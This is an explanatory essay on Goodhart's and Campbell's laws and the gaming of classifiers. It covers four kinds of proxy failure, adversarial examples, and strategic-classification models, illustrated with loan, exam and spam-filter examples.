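# Gaming and Evasion of Classifiers: Goodhart's Law and Whether Designers Should Assume Subversion

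## Classifiers, proxies and Goodhart's law

A classifier is a rule that sorts inputs into categories. The input might be an email, a loan application, a photograph of a face or a paragraph written by an AI system, and the category might be "spam", "eligible" or "under eighteen". Some classifiers are a page of criteria written by an official, and others are large statistical models trained on millions of past cases. In either case, anyone who stands to gain or lose by the result has a reason to change the input. Economists, social scientists and computer security researchers have all studied what happens then, mostly under different names, of which Goodhart's law is the best known.

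### How a classifier reaches a decision

A bank deciding whom to lend to cannot know in advance whether an applicant will repay. It has an application form and a credit record, which show the applicant's yearly income, years at the current address, and late payments in the past two years. Each of these facts is a feature. The bank also has records of its old loans, with the same facts about each borrower and whether they repaid. Its analysts can use these records to work out how much weight to give each feature.

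Suppose they end up with a simple points system (the numbers here are invented). An applicant gets one point per £1,000 of income and two points per year at the same address, and loses ten points per late payment. Someone who earns £30,000, has lived in the same flat for four years and has paid late once gets

30 + 8 − 10 = 28.

That number is the score. The threshold is the score at which the decision changes, and if the bank sets it at 30, this applicant is refused a loan. A higher threshold keeps out more people who would default, but also more who would have repaid. Past data alone can't determine where to set it, because the bank also has to decide which mistake costs it more.

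A threshold also concentrates the incentive to raise a score among people just below it. One more year at that address, whether real or only claimed, would add two points to our applicant's score and secure the loan, but it would make no difference to somebody who already scores 60. *Holding Accountability to Account* (Rothstein, 2008), a review of performance incentives in public services, describes the same effect in American schools. Where the law held schools accountable for how many pupils passed a proficiency mark, teachers concentrated on the "bubble" pupils just below it, possibly at the expense of those far below and those already above.

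The bank uses years at an address as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what it wants to know, which is whether the applicant will repay. Nearly every classifier relies on proxies, because what its user cares about usually can't be observed when the decision has to be made. Repayment lies in the future, and the intention behind an email is in the sender's head. Even the bank's record of "who repaid" is probably a proxy, since nobody waits twenty-five years for a mortgage to finish before training a model on it. Analysts more likely count who kept up payments for the first two years.

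People also often pick a measure because the data are already available, as Manheim (2023) observed in *Building less-flawed metrics*. Manheim's example is the h-index, a score for scientists (an h of 20 means twenty papers with at least twenty citations each). Its inventor recommended it partly because anyone could find it easily by sorting a citation database. Sometimes people don't agree on what to measure. Rothstein recounts that Clarence Ridley and Herbert Simon, surveying city services in 1938, thought the most serious obstacle was stating the objectives of those services in measurable terms. They asked, for instance, whether a judgement of a library should take account of the quality of the books it lends.

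Proxies can still be useful. In the bank's old loans, years at an address did correlate with repayment, but those borrowers filled in the address line without knowing that each year was worth two points.

### Goodhart's remark

Charles Goodhart was an economist at the Bank of England, and his law arose from a problem in managing money. In the early 1970s the Bank's economists were estimating equations for the demand for money, which relate how much money people and firms hold to things like income and interest rates. Hacche's 1974 Bank paper, *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, quotes an earlier colleague's conclusion that such equations explained the past accurately enough "to be a useful guide for monetary policy". In 1971 the authorities had changed how they managed money and credit, and Hacche re-examined the equations in light of what had happened since. In a reprint of his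 original paper, Goodhart (1984) called the experience of running the new system "troublesome and at times unhappy".

The law comes from Goodhart (1975), *Problems of monetary management*. Goodhart wrote that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". One reason this happens in finance, according to a reference book quoted by McIntyre (2000), is that banks can easily devise new types of financial assets. If the authorities restrict one kind of deposit, banks can offer a close substitute that isn't counted. Spending then continues, but the official total no longer tracks it.

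Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, gives the example of wedding rings, whose sales in April probably predict weddings in June and births a year or so later. But a government that tried to slow population growth by restricting ring sales would fail, because couples can marry without rings and have children without marrying. Steele also quotes Goodhart's own explanation that relationships found in past data depended on the policy in force at the time, so they may not continue under a different one.

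The American economist Robert Lucas made a very similar point about economic models, now usually called the Lucas critique. Steele thinks it is the less pessimistic of the two, because Lucas allowed that a forecaster can try to model how people would react to a new policy instead of assuming that they will behave as before.

Goodhart's wording covers "any" regularity, which is too strong if taken literally. Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, points out that a thermostat both measures and targets a room's temperature, and temperature remains a good measure of what the thermostat is meant to control. The number of smallpox infections was also a very good guide to whether the campaign against smallpox was working. Unintended Consequences' *A New Morality of Attainment* reports another counterexample from the economist Noah Smith, who notes that governments have pushed hand-washing for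 years and it is still associated with less disease. In the first two cases the target is what people care about, and in the third it is a cause of what they care about. Steele suspects that Goodhart overstated the point for effect, and Goodhart, in an interview quoted in Radix UK's *Big data*, called it "a throwaway line in a speech".

These exemptions are of limited help for classifiers, since most classifiers rely only on proxies. The smallpox example is also imperfect, because a health officer whose job depends on the number of infections can leave some out of the report.

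### Campbell's law

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who wrote about how to evaluate social programmes, was concerned with that second kind of trouble. Campbell's law dates from the same decade as Goodhart's, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) acknowledge in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that Campbell may well have formulated his first. Campbell argued that the more weight officials give an indicator when making decisions about people, the stronger the temptation to corrupt it, and the more likely the indicator is to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it was meant to monitor.

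Rothstein distinguishes this from the better-known Hawthorne effect, named after a factory where workers in the 1920s worked harder because researchers were watching. Those workers had no stake in the findings, whereas Campbell had in mind people who do and who may even commit fraud to look better than they are.

Campbell claims both that the indicator goes bad and that the activity behind it does too, though the second claim is easy to overlook. One of his examples was the count of enemy dead in the Vietnam War. Soldiers made the number false by reclassifying dead civilians as enemy. Worse, units sometimes attacked villages in order to have a number to report. Rothstein's examples from schools are milder but have the same structure. Some schools raised their average scores by holding weak pupils back in the year before the tested one, or by suspending them so that they would miss the test,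 and those pupils lost schooling.

Goodhart's and Campbell's laws describe different failures. In Manheim's account, Goodhart was an economist who noticed that an inference breaks down when the rules change, while Campbell was a social scientist who watched people exploit a metric. The loan example can illustrate Goodhart's law. Suppose long-settled people repay more often because they tend to have steady jobs, and the bank, hoping for more borrowers like them, starts paying its customers a bonus for not moving house. People who would have moved now stay, but their jobs are no steadier than before. The number of years at an address therefore predicts repayment less well, even though every form is truthful.

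Now suppose instead that branch staff earn commission on approved loans and hear about the two points. While a customer is filling in the form, they mention that the parents' address would do just as well. The feature is now false, and a conversation that used to be about whether the customer could afford a loan has become coaching, which is an example of Campbell's law. In the first case, the bank's analysts can largely fix the problem by re-estimating the weights on fresh data, but here the staff would adapt their coaching to the new weights.

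People in the technology industry usually cite Goodhart for both his own law and Campbell's. A 2026 note, *Goodhart's and Campbell's Law are different*, quotes Cat Hicks's view that "most of the time we mean Campbell's law". Manipulation of classifiers mostly falls under Campbell's law, but a proxy can also fail when nobody manipulates it. Manheim and Garrabrant sort proxy failures into four types, roughly by whether manipulation is involved.

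The best-known wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article on audit in British universities. Strathern took the idea from Keith Hoskin, who had written a year earlier that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure" and had credited it to Goodhart. Strathern was writing about examinations rather than money, and said that the more people come to expect good exam results, the worse exams become at telling one candidate from another, which is more or less a remark about a classifier. As Davies complains, the short version leaves out part of Goodhart's idea, because his "statistical regularity" is a relationship between two things and Strathern's "measure" is only one of them.

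### "What gets measured gets managed"

Managers have a more optimistic saying about measurement, "what gets measured gets managed", which they tend to credit to the management writer Peter Drucker. Ness Labs' *The fallacy of "what gets measured gets managed"* says that Drucker never said it and that the idea probably comes from a 1956 paper by V. F. Ridgway. The wording seems to come from later commentary on that paper. Drucker also never said that you can't manage what you can't measure, according to Zak's *Measurement Myopia*, a column for the Drucker Institute. Drucker did make a different point about measurement, in a passage in the collection *The Daily Drucker*: "The act of measurement changes both the event and the observer."

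If the maxim does descend from Ridgway, it reverses his paper's argument. Ridgway thought performance measures were useful but worried about people relying on them without knowing their side effects. In one case summarised by the accounting professor James R. Martin, an employment office judged its interviewers by the number of interviews they held, so they rushed them and placed very few applicants in jobs. In another, investigators with a quota of eight cases a month picked easy ones towards the end of the month, while urgent but difficult cases waited. According to Psych Safety's entry on Ridgway's paper, *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements*, later writers most often quote its point that staff treat even a measure meant purely for information as a definition of what matters in the job.

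*Measure, manage, manipulate* (Reagle, 2014) argues that measures which become targets soon attract manipulation, a view Reagle reached by studying ratings on a photo-sharing site. Users there rated their friends up and their enemies down, and inflated their own standing. When the site made ratings non-anonymous to stop this, people became too generous instead. Replacing "managed" with "manipulated" shifts attention from the manager, who uses a number to improve what it measures, to the people being measured, who also notice the number and act on it.

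### Gaming and evasion

Manipulation is any change someone makes to an input in order to alter a classifier's decision. Gaming, one of its two forms, is manipulation by someone who wants a favourable decision about themselves or their work without becoming better qualified for it. The applicant who adds a year to the address line is gaming. The rat catchers of colonial Hanoi were also gaming, in a story retold in a University of Bonn (2023) interview about research on failing proxies. The French government paid a reward for each rat's tail. Soon people saw live rats without tails, presumably left to breed, and some residents set up rat farms.

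Evasion is manipulation by someone trying to hide what a detector is meant to find, such as a spammer who misspells "lottery" to get a message past a filter. The distinction between gaming and evasion matters because the people involved have different goals and can put in different amounts of effort. Most loan applicants are ordinary customers who have one application to make and some reluctance to lie on it, whereas a spammer can send a thousand variants in a morning and keep whichever gets through.

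The researchers in the Bonn interview believe that, as a general principle, using a proxy always creates pressure that pushes the measure away from its goal. Opinions differ on how often that pressure makes the measure fail. Some hold that any classifier worth building will attract manipulation, and that its designer should plan for this from the start. Others answer that most classifiers never face a serious attack, and that defending all of them as if they did would waste money and reduce accuracy.

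## Four ways a proxy fails, and which of them need an adversary

Manheim and Garrabrant describe a "regulator" who cares about a goal but can see only a proxy for it, and who accepts every case in which the proxy reaches some threshold. The bank that lends to anyone with 30 points is one example. The relationship between proxy and goal can break down in four ways, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Only the adversarial failure involves someone whose aims differ from the regulator's.

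### Regressional failure

Regressional failure occurs because an imperfect proxy equals the goal plus some error, so choosing cases with a high proxy value means choosing partly for the goal and partly for the error.

Take a college that admits students by an entrance exam (again with made-up numbers). Each candidate's score is

score = true quality + noise,

where the noise covers things like a bad night's sleep or a question that happened to suit. Measure everything from the average, so that a typical candidate has zero of each. Suppose also that the noise has nothing to do with quality, that both follow a bell curve, and that both have the same variance, which is a measure of how widely values spread.

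Some of the candidates who scored two points above average are 1.5 points better than average and had half a point of luck. Because luck and quality have the same spread, just as many are half a point better than average and had 1.5 points of luck. Across these two groups, the average quality is one point above the overall average. The same pairing works for every other way of reaching a score of two, so the college should expect candidates with this score to be one point above average in quality, half of what their scores suggest.

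When the spreads differ, the rule is

expected quality = score × variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of noise).

If the noise had only a third of the variance of quality, the fraction would be three quarters, and a score of two would mean an expected quality of 1.5. The gap between score and expected quality disappears only when there is no noise, which is why Manheim and Garrabrant say nobody can avoid this failure.

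This failure needs no dishonesty. Every candidate in the example sat the exam fairly, and the examiners marked it correctly. If the candidates who scored two sat another exam of the same kind, their luck on the new exam would average zero, so their average score would fall to about one. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A college that didn't know about it might suspect that somebody had leaked the first exam.

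The error can also be systematic. Manheim points out that pupils who take easier classes get higher grades, other things being equal. A college that selects on grades may therefore end up with students who care more about grades than about learning, even if the policy changes no pupil's behaviour.

In the bell-curve case the damage is mild. A candidate who scores two is still likely to be better than one who scores one, so the college should keep admitting the top scorers but expect less of them than their scores suggest. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, rates this failure as the easiest of the four to overcome, because a user can in principle calculate the correction, though doing so is often impractical. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call the bell-curve case "benign". As the college raises its threshold,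 the expected quality of the admitted students keeps rising, but the correlation between their scores and their quality falls towards zero. Their scores become nearly identical, and the small differences that remain are mostly noise.

The problem gets worse if very large errors are fairly common. Suppose the bank receives 10,000 applications, and in one in 500 a clerk types an extra zero on the income. That makes 20 errors, and an applicant who earns £30,000 gets about 300 points for income instead of 30. If the bank lends to the top 2,000 applicants, those errors barely matter. If it has money for only 20 loans, nearly all of them will go to people with a typing error, who are on average ordinary applicants. The bank ends up with worse borrowers by being choosier, even though nobody has lied.

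In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish mathematically between a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the proxy higher does nothing more for the goal, and a strong form, in which it harms the goal. The strong form can appear when extreme errors are more common than extreme values of the goal. In such cases, by their rough rule, even a proxy that has a 0.99 correlation with the goal may become counterproductive if the user selects fewer than the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995. El-Mhamdi and Hoang mostly assumed that errors fall on good and bad cases alike. Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped that assumption and constructed an example in which the largest errors fall mainly on the worst cases, so a high enough threshold selects the worst of all.

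### Extremal failure

Extremal failure happens when a proxy takes values far from those where anyone has checked it. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal failure to the difference between interpolation (estimating between known points) and extrapolation (estimating beyond them).

The bank's points system gives two points for each year at the same address. If nearly all its past borrowers had moved within the last fifteen years, a straight line may have fitted them well. Now a pensioner applies with an income of £9,000 and sixty years in the same house. The score is 9 + 120 = 129, more than four times the threshold, and most of it comes from extending the line to where the bank had little or no data. Manheim and Garrabrant call this "model insufficiency", because a better model of the same relationship would have avoided it.

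Their other kind of extremal failure is a change of regime, where the relationship is different beyond some point. Their example is an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024) describes what looks like a case from classification. Binoculars detects machine-written text. Detectors of its kind rely on how easily a language model can predict the words, because machine-written text tends to be predictable. But the US Constitution is also extremely predictable, because it appears so often in training data that language models have largely memorised it. Of the eleven famous texts the researchers tested, it got the most machine-like score, and three of the eleven fell on the machine side of the threshold.

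High predictability in ordinary prose suggests that a machine wrote it, but very high predictability may just mean that the text is famous. A teacher who tried to be fair by accusing only the pupils with the most machine-like essays could still accuse one who had copied out the Constitution by hand. The researchers note that flagging copied text might suit someone looking for plagiarism.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that a common type of neural network almost always becomes more confident as inputs move far from its training data, when it would help if it became less confident. These networks are built out of straight pieces, so far enough from the data their scores keep growing along a straight line, as the pensioner's points did. The paper also introduced a training method for image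 classifiers that lowers confidence far from the data, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary images.

### Causal failure

In causal failure, the regulator's own action changes the relationship between proxy and goal. The bank's bonus for customers who don't move house failed in this way. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a company that uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. If it builds enough of them in one place, they slow the wind, and the model is no longer accurate there. Manheim and Garrabrant stress that the original model may have been correct.

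In a well-known medical case from 1997, researchers trained a model on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die, hoping to find those whom doctors could safely send home. Patients with asthma appeared to be at lower risk than others. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, explain that these patients survived because they were more likely to go straight to intensive care. A hospital that sent them home because of their low predicted risk would have removed the care that kept their risk low. In a 1989 set of pneumonia records, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, found that a history of asthma was associated with 20% lower odds of death, and a history of chest pain with more than 30% lower odds.

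When other researchers noticed the problem in 2015, they changed the weight on asthma by hand. Lasko and colleagues think this missed the point, because the model had correctly predicted who would survive with the usual hospital care, but its users wanted to know who would survive without it.

A classifier can cause harm in this way even while its predictions remain accurate. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) imagine a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with terminal cancer. It treats only those who a model predicts will live longest, who are the patients with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients who would have benefited. They die sooner, and the gap in survival between the two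 groups widens. The model now separates the groups better than before, so an administrator who checks only its accuracy would conclude that it is working well.

Strictly speaking, this example falls outside Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, which requires the statistical relationship to collapse, but predicted survival still tracks actual survival. The hospital's mistake was to treat predicted survival as a proxy for how much a patient would gain from treatment.

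### Adversarial failure

Adversarial failure occurs when someone whose goals differ from the regulator's causes the collapse. Sometimes that person already had those goals. Spammers, for example, had things to sell before anyone built a filter. In other cases, the regulator creates the motive by offering a reward. People in Hanoi had little reason to collect rats' tails until the French government paid for them. Manheim and Garrabrant call this second kind of case a "cobra effect", after a similar story about a reward for dead cobras in British India.

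People who manipulate a classifier mostly exploit the other three failures. A spammer who sends a thousand versions of a message and keeps whichever gets through exploits the noise in the filter's scores. One who misspells "lottery" moves the message to a region where the filter has seen few examples. A loan applicant who gives their parents' address changes the feature without changing what made it informative. All these errors would sometimes occur by accident, but someone looking for them can produce them deliberately and repeatedly.

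An adversary in this sense doesn't have to wish the statistician any harm. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) describes people who alter the data about themselves whenever a more favorable prediction makes it worthwhile.

### Are adversarial examples a case of Goodhart's law?

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. The best-known examples are photographs with pixel changes too slight for a person to notice that still change an image classifier's answer. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) sort attackers by what they want, know and can do, and remark in passing that resistance to such inputs is an instance of Goodhart's law. A classifier's "cat" score is a good guide to whether an ordinary photograph shows a cat, but somebody who adjusts an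 image specifically to raise that score can make it very high even when the image shows no cat.

John_Maxwell (2019) disagrees in *The Goodhart Game*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, and considers the comparison little more than an "intuition pump", meaning that it is suggestive but doesn't explain much. The post is mainly about AI systems that learn what people want from examples and then look for the option with the highest score. Such a system may settle on an option that it has scored wrongly, but no adversary chose that option to exploit the error. On this view, the two problems have little in common except that every model gets some inputs wrong.

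The post then uses a calculation to show how little an attacker needs. Suppose a binary classifier (one with two possible answers) is right 99% of the time, and an attacker has another that is right 99.9% of the time. If their errors are independent, we should expect the following results from 100,000 inputs.

| Which classifier is wrong | Calculation | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Only the weaker | 100,000 × 0.01 × 0.999 | 999 |
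| Only the stronger | 100,000 × 0.99 × 0.001 | 99 |
| Both | 100,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 | 1 |

When there are only two possible answers, two classifiers that are both wrong give the same answer, so they disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong. That happens on 999 + 99 = 1,098 inputs, and the weaker classifier is wrong on 999 of these, or about 10 in every 11. An attacker can therefore search for disagreements, and most of them will be inputs that the weaker classifier gets wrong.

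The assumption of independence is doubtful, because models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes. But the weaker classifier is vulnerable even without it. If every input that fools the stronger one also fools the weaker, they will disagree on only 900 inputs, and the weaker will be wrong on all of them. The assumption that the attacker has the better classifier matters more, since a disagreement between two equally accurate ones doesn't reveal which is wrong. In practice attackers often do have something better, as when a spammer already knows that the message is spam.

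John_Maxwell concludes that any classifier with any error is vulnerable in theory, and that a complete solution would require 100% accuracy on every task. The post therefore suggests that researchers study Goodhart's law more directly, through a game in which a program receives some data about an unknown function and must either guess where the function is highest or decline to answer. Adversarial examples then become an odd special case in which the program must choose between two inputs, one picked by an enemy to deceive it.

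The commenter Gurkenglas objected that the calculation treats too many errors as adversarial examples. A cat detector might be perfect except that it also calls close-ups of the sun cats. A better detector would disagree with it about those pictures, but Gurkenglas would not count them as adversarial examples, because they are nothing like any image an attacker would probably start from. John_Maxwell replied that they do count if somebody can use them deliberately to fool the detector. Gilmer and colleagues also use that definition and acknowledge that it is broader than the usual one, so the reply seems fair in an argument about their paper.

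Still, the objection points to a limit of the calculation, which covers errors of any kind, while most attackers need a particular one. A spammer wants one advertisement to get through and gains nothing from learning that the filter misfiles a gardening newsletter. In a dissenting passage, Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper with Gilmer, says he thinks the volume of errors usually matters less for security than whether attackers can find them easily and use them repeatedly.

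Gilmer and colleagues are right under Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions. The attacker has different goals, and their search breaks the link between the score and what it is meant to measure. The claim that Goodhart's law involves no adversary is true of regressional, extremal and causal failure, but it leaves out people who game a measure on purpose, including those Campbell worried about.

The post is nevertheless right that who chooses the inputs matters to designers. A system that picks from many options can take one that resembles options people have already rated highly, but a spam filter can't choose its mail. Caution about unfamiliar inputs therefore protects the first kind of system much better than the second.

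### What a designer faces without an enemy

Of the four failures, only adversarial failure requires somebody else with a stake in the decision. Regressional failure occurs even if nobody tries to manipulate the classifier, because every proxy contains some error. Extremal failure is likely wherever unusual inputs turn up, and a user who accepts only the highest scores will meet more of them. Causal failure depends on what the owner does with the results. A model that decides who gets intensive care affects who survives, whereas software that sorts holiday photographs has no effect on what is in them.

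A classifier's poor performance is therefore weak evidence of manipulation. If the first students the college admits using the exam do worse than their scores suggested, regression to the mean is the likelier explanation, because no tutor could have studied the exam yet. A gap that widens over the following years fits gaming better, though it also fits a causal change that the owner brought about. The bank could tell gaming from such a change by checking the addresses on some of its forms, since only the coaching made any of them false.

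## A mathematical model of people who respond to a published rule

Children from homes with many books tend to do better at school, so a school that chose its pupils with a statistical model might count the books in each applicant's home. Parents who heard about this could then buy many books that nobody will read. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues begin *Strategic Classification* (2015) with this example. They then ask how well the school can still choose if it expects parents to buy books and knows roughly what books cost. Like Robert Lucas, they think it is possible to model such reactions in advance.

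### Jury and Contestant

The model is a game with two players. Jury publishes a classifier f, which gives each input x a value of +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). Contestant, who stands for all the applicants, sees f and can change x into some other input y at a cost c(x, y). Contestant chooses the y that makes

f(y) − c(x, y)

as large as possible.

An applicant whom f rejects gets −1 by staying put and 1 − c(x, y) by moving to an input that f accepts. Moving is better if 1 − c(x, y) is greater than −1, so people move only when the cost is below 2, the gap between +1 and −1. If that gap represents a loan worth £400 to the applicant, a cost of 1 represents £200. Applicants whom f already accepts have no reason to move, and the model assumes that anyone who would break even stays put.

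If h(x) is the correct answer for someone whose original input was x, Jury's payoff is the share of people for whom the final decision matches h(x). The model assumes that nothing applicants do in response to the rule changes the correct answer, so buying unread books never makes a child a better pupil. Jury has to commit to the rule before anyone responds, which makes this a Stackelberg game.

Hardt and colleagues use "gaming" to mean behaviour that gives someone an unintended advantage without breaking any rules. But a lie would work the same way in the mathematics, with the risk of getting caught as part of its cost.

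### Moving the threshold

Suppose applicants' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10, people who start at 5 or above are qualified, and each added point costs 1. Applicants will then raise their scores if they need fewer than two extra points to get in. If Jury sets the threshold at 5, everyone who started above 3 gets in. Those who started between 3 and 5 are unqualified, so Jury is wrong about 20% of applicants.

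If Jury raises the threshold to 7, only people who start above 5 can afford the move, and the decisions are right again. (Someone at exactly 5 would have to pay the full 2 and stays put, but that is a negligible share of applicants.)

| Threshold | Who gets in | Jury's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Everyone above 3 | 20%, all unqualified people who get in |
| 6 | Everyone above 4 | 10%, all unqualified people who get in |
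| 7 | Everyone above 5 | None |
| 8 | Everyone above 6 | 10%, all qualified people who miss out |

With the threshold at 7, the scores have become less informative, because everybody who started between 5 and 7 now has exactly 7 and Jury can't tell them apart. In that sense the old regularity has collapsed, much as Goodhart said it would. But the classifier makes no more mistakes than it would if nobody gamed it, because points are hard enough to gain that unqualified people can't reach 7.

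Qualified people with scores between 5 and 7 must now buy points they shouldn't need, which is easier for some groups than for others. The correction also works only if people do buy points. If nobody did, Jury would reject everyone between 5 and 7 by using a threshold of 7, and would again be wrong about 20% of applicants.

### When Jury can find a good rule

In the example Jury knew who was qualified and had only one number to choose. A real designer has a sample of past cases and many features. Hardt and colleagues proved that the problem is still manageable if the cost of moving is "separable", which means that it has the form

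c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}.

In the simplest case, c₁ and c₂ are the same function, and each position has a single price, however someone reached it. Moving from a home with 50 books to one with 100 costs whatever the extra 50 books cost, and moving down is free. This form also lets people trade one feature for another. A family could sell 50 books, spend the money on something else the school counts, and pay nothing on balance, though this won't be true of every feature.

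With separable costs, Jury can ignore complicated rules. Under any rule, applicants will move to the accepted position with the lowest cost, so its cost determines who gets in. Jury loses nothing by also accepting every position that costs more. The best rule is therefore a cost threshold, and Jury only has to find the right one.

The algorithm does this by testing one threshold for each past case in the sample. It sets the threshold about 2 above that person's starting position, works out who in the sample would get in after moving, and counts the mistakes. It then keeps the threshold with the fewest mistakes. On a large sample of applicants from the 0-to-10 example, it would choose a threshold close to 7.

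Write OPT for the best accuracy that any classifier could reach once people respond. Hardt and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, their algorithm finds an f for which

Pr[h(x) = f(Δ(x))] ≥ OPT − ε,

where Δ(x) is the position that someone who starts at x moves to. Jury can choose the margins ε and δ. The algorithm is efficient, in the sense that the number of past cases and the computing time it needs grow only moderately as Jury makes those margins smaller. Surprisingly, this remains true even when h is so complicated that no efficient method could learn it in the ordinary setting. Applicants' movements blur the fine detail of h, so Jury has no use for it.

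However, OPT itself may be low. Under separable costs, two people with the same c₁ always get the same decision, so Jury can separate the qualified from the unqualified only as well as c₁ does. If the number of books in a home is a poor predictor of whether a child is qualified, even the best threshold on books will choose pupils badly.

For general costs, finding a rule that comes very close to OPT is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. This holds even if Jury knows the right answer for every member of the population, and even if costs behave like distances, so that a move costs the same in both directions and a detour never costs less than moving directly.

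For their proof, Hardt and colleagues construct populations in which every move has a cost of either 1.5, low enough to be worthwhile, or 2.5, which is too high. In these populations, Jury can do appreciably better than rejecting everybody only if a certain logical formula has a solution, and deciding whether such formulas have solutions is a standard hard problem.

"Very close" means within 1/|X|^η, where |X| is the size of the population and η is any fixed positive number. With a million people and η = ½, that is within 0.1 percentage points. The theorem doesn't rule out an efficient method that always gets within, say, five percentage points of the best. The algorithm also extends to cost functions that are the minimum of k separable ones, although its running time grows exponentially with k.

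Later researchers asked whether any number of examples would be enough for a designer with unlimited computing time to learn a good rule. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026) lists several kinds of rule and cost for which the answer is yes, but proves that people's responses can make a learnable problem unlearnable even when costs are very simple. This can happen because Jury has to learn the combined effect of the rule and everyone's reaction to it, which can be far more complex than the rule alone.

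Lechner and Urner (2022), in *Learning Losses for Strategic Classification*, avoid this by also counting it as a mistake when a rule rejects someone who could move to a position it accepts, whether or not that person is qualified. A designer who wants to minimise these mistakes can learn from examples in every case where ordinary learning is possible. The threshold of 7 would do badly by this standard, since it relies on qualified people moving.

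### A test on Brazilian review spam

Hardt and colleagues tested their algorithm on data from Apontador, a Brazilian social network where people review local places. The data set had 7,076 short reviews, half of them labelled as spam. They used the 15 of its 60 features that best separated spam from the rest, and rescaled each to have a standard deviation of 1.

They then had to decide what each change would cost a spammer. Most of these features are technically easy to alter, so they thought of cost as lost revenue. Removing a web address or phone number defeats the purpose of an advertisement, so they set its cost at 1 per standard deviation. They set the same cost for gaining followers. Adding words or capital letters cost only 0.1, because a spammer can do either without losing customers. They called these values "rather arbitrary".

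The researchers calculated how a sender with these costs would best respond to each classifier, rather than observing real spammers. They compared their own algorithm with a linear support vector machine, a standard method that separates two classes with a straight boundary and doesn't account for gaming. They made the test harder for their algorithm by adding random errors to the cost weights it was given and leaving out a part of the true cost that wasn't separable.

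Their algorithm was more accurate than the standard method even when senders could make only small changes, and even when the weights it assumed pointed about 23 degrees away from the true ones. They also tried a hybrid, which treats the standard classifier's score as one more thing that takes effort to change, and it was more accurate over a wide range of conditions.

This is good evidence that the method tolerates moderate errors about costs, but weaker evidence about real spammers, because the simulated ones behaved just as the theory assumes. They saw the whole rule, calculated the best reply and changed only the 15 features.

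### When Jury is wrong about the costs

Larger errors about costs can undo the correction. Suppose Jury sets the threshold at 7 because it believes each point costs 1, but a point actually costs 0.5. Applicants can now gain up to four points, so everyone above 3 gets in and Jury is back to 20% mistakes. The threshold should have been 9. At a cost of 0.4 per point it would have to be 10, and below 0.4 no threshold on the scale is high enough.

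A cautious designer can plan for a range of costs instead of a single figure. If Jury knows only that a point costs between 0.5 and 1, thresholds of 7 and 9 could each misclassify 20% of people, whereas a threshold of 8 never misclassifies more than 10%. Podimata's 2025 survey, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, describes 2024 work by Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld that uses the same idea. They showed that a designer who trains against one assumed cost gets no useful general guarantee unless the assumption is exactly right, and they devised an efficient method that minimises the worst case over a family of costs.

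Lechner and Urner replaced costs with a map of which inputs can pass for which others. They proved that small errors in this map cause only a limited increase in mistakes, as they define mistakes, and gave conditions under which a designer can learn the map from data. Researchers have also measured costs directly, in a field experiment in Kenya.

A classifier may also change the cost of gaming it. If a school counts applicants' books for long enough, somebody will probably start renting books to them. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) models a firm whose decisions affect the future cost of gaming by an amount it doesn't know. The paper cites earlier findings that lax oversight lowers the cost of manipulation and makes it more common. For such a firm, a threshold that is right this year may be too low next year even if applicants are no more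 dishonest.

### Applicants who see only part of the rule

Hardt and colleagues assumed that everyone can read the rule, partly because they wanted classifiers that would still work after being published. Podimata notes that in practice people seldom have full information about how others judge them, and researchers haven't settled on a standard way to model what people do know.

The 0-to-10 example, again with points at 1 each, shows why hiding a rule can either help or hurt. Suppose applicants know only last year's threshold, which was 5. If Jury secretly raises it to 5.1, it rejects everyone who bought points to reach exactly 5, and wrongly rejects only the 1% of applicants whose true scores are between 5 and 5.1. But if Jury raises it to 7, qualified people between 5 and 7 will think they are safe and buy no points, so Jury will wrongly reject 20% of applicants. The small change also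 works only once, since next year people will aim for 5.1.

Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, studied a long series of applicants who respond to a weighted average of past rules. In the worst case, hiding the current rule multiplies the decision-maker's mistakes by roughly one of two factors, depending on the circumstances. The first is 1/(1 − γ), where γ measures how slowly applicants forget old rules, and it equals 10 when γ = 0.9. The second is the largest number of different starting positions that can end up looking the same.

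Part of the reason is that people who know the rule, and know they can't meet it, stay where they are, so the decision-maker learns what they are really like. People who have to guess the rule may move anyway, and the decision-maker then can't tell where they started. These are worst-case results for decision-makers who don't randomise, so an ordinary lender might lose much less.

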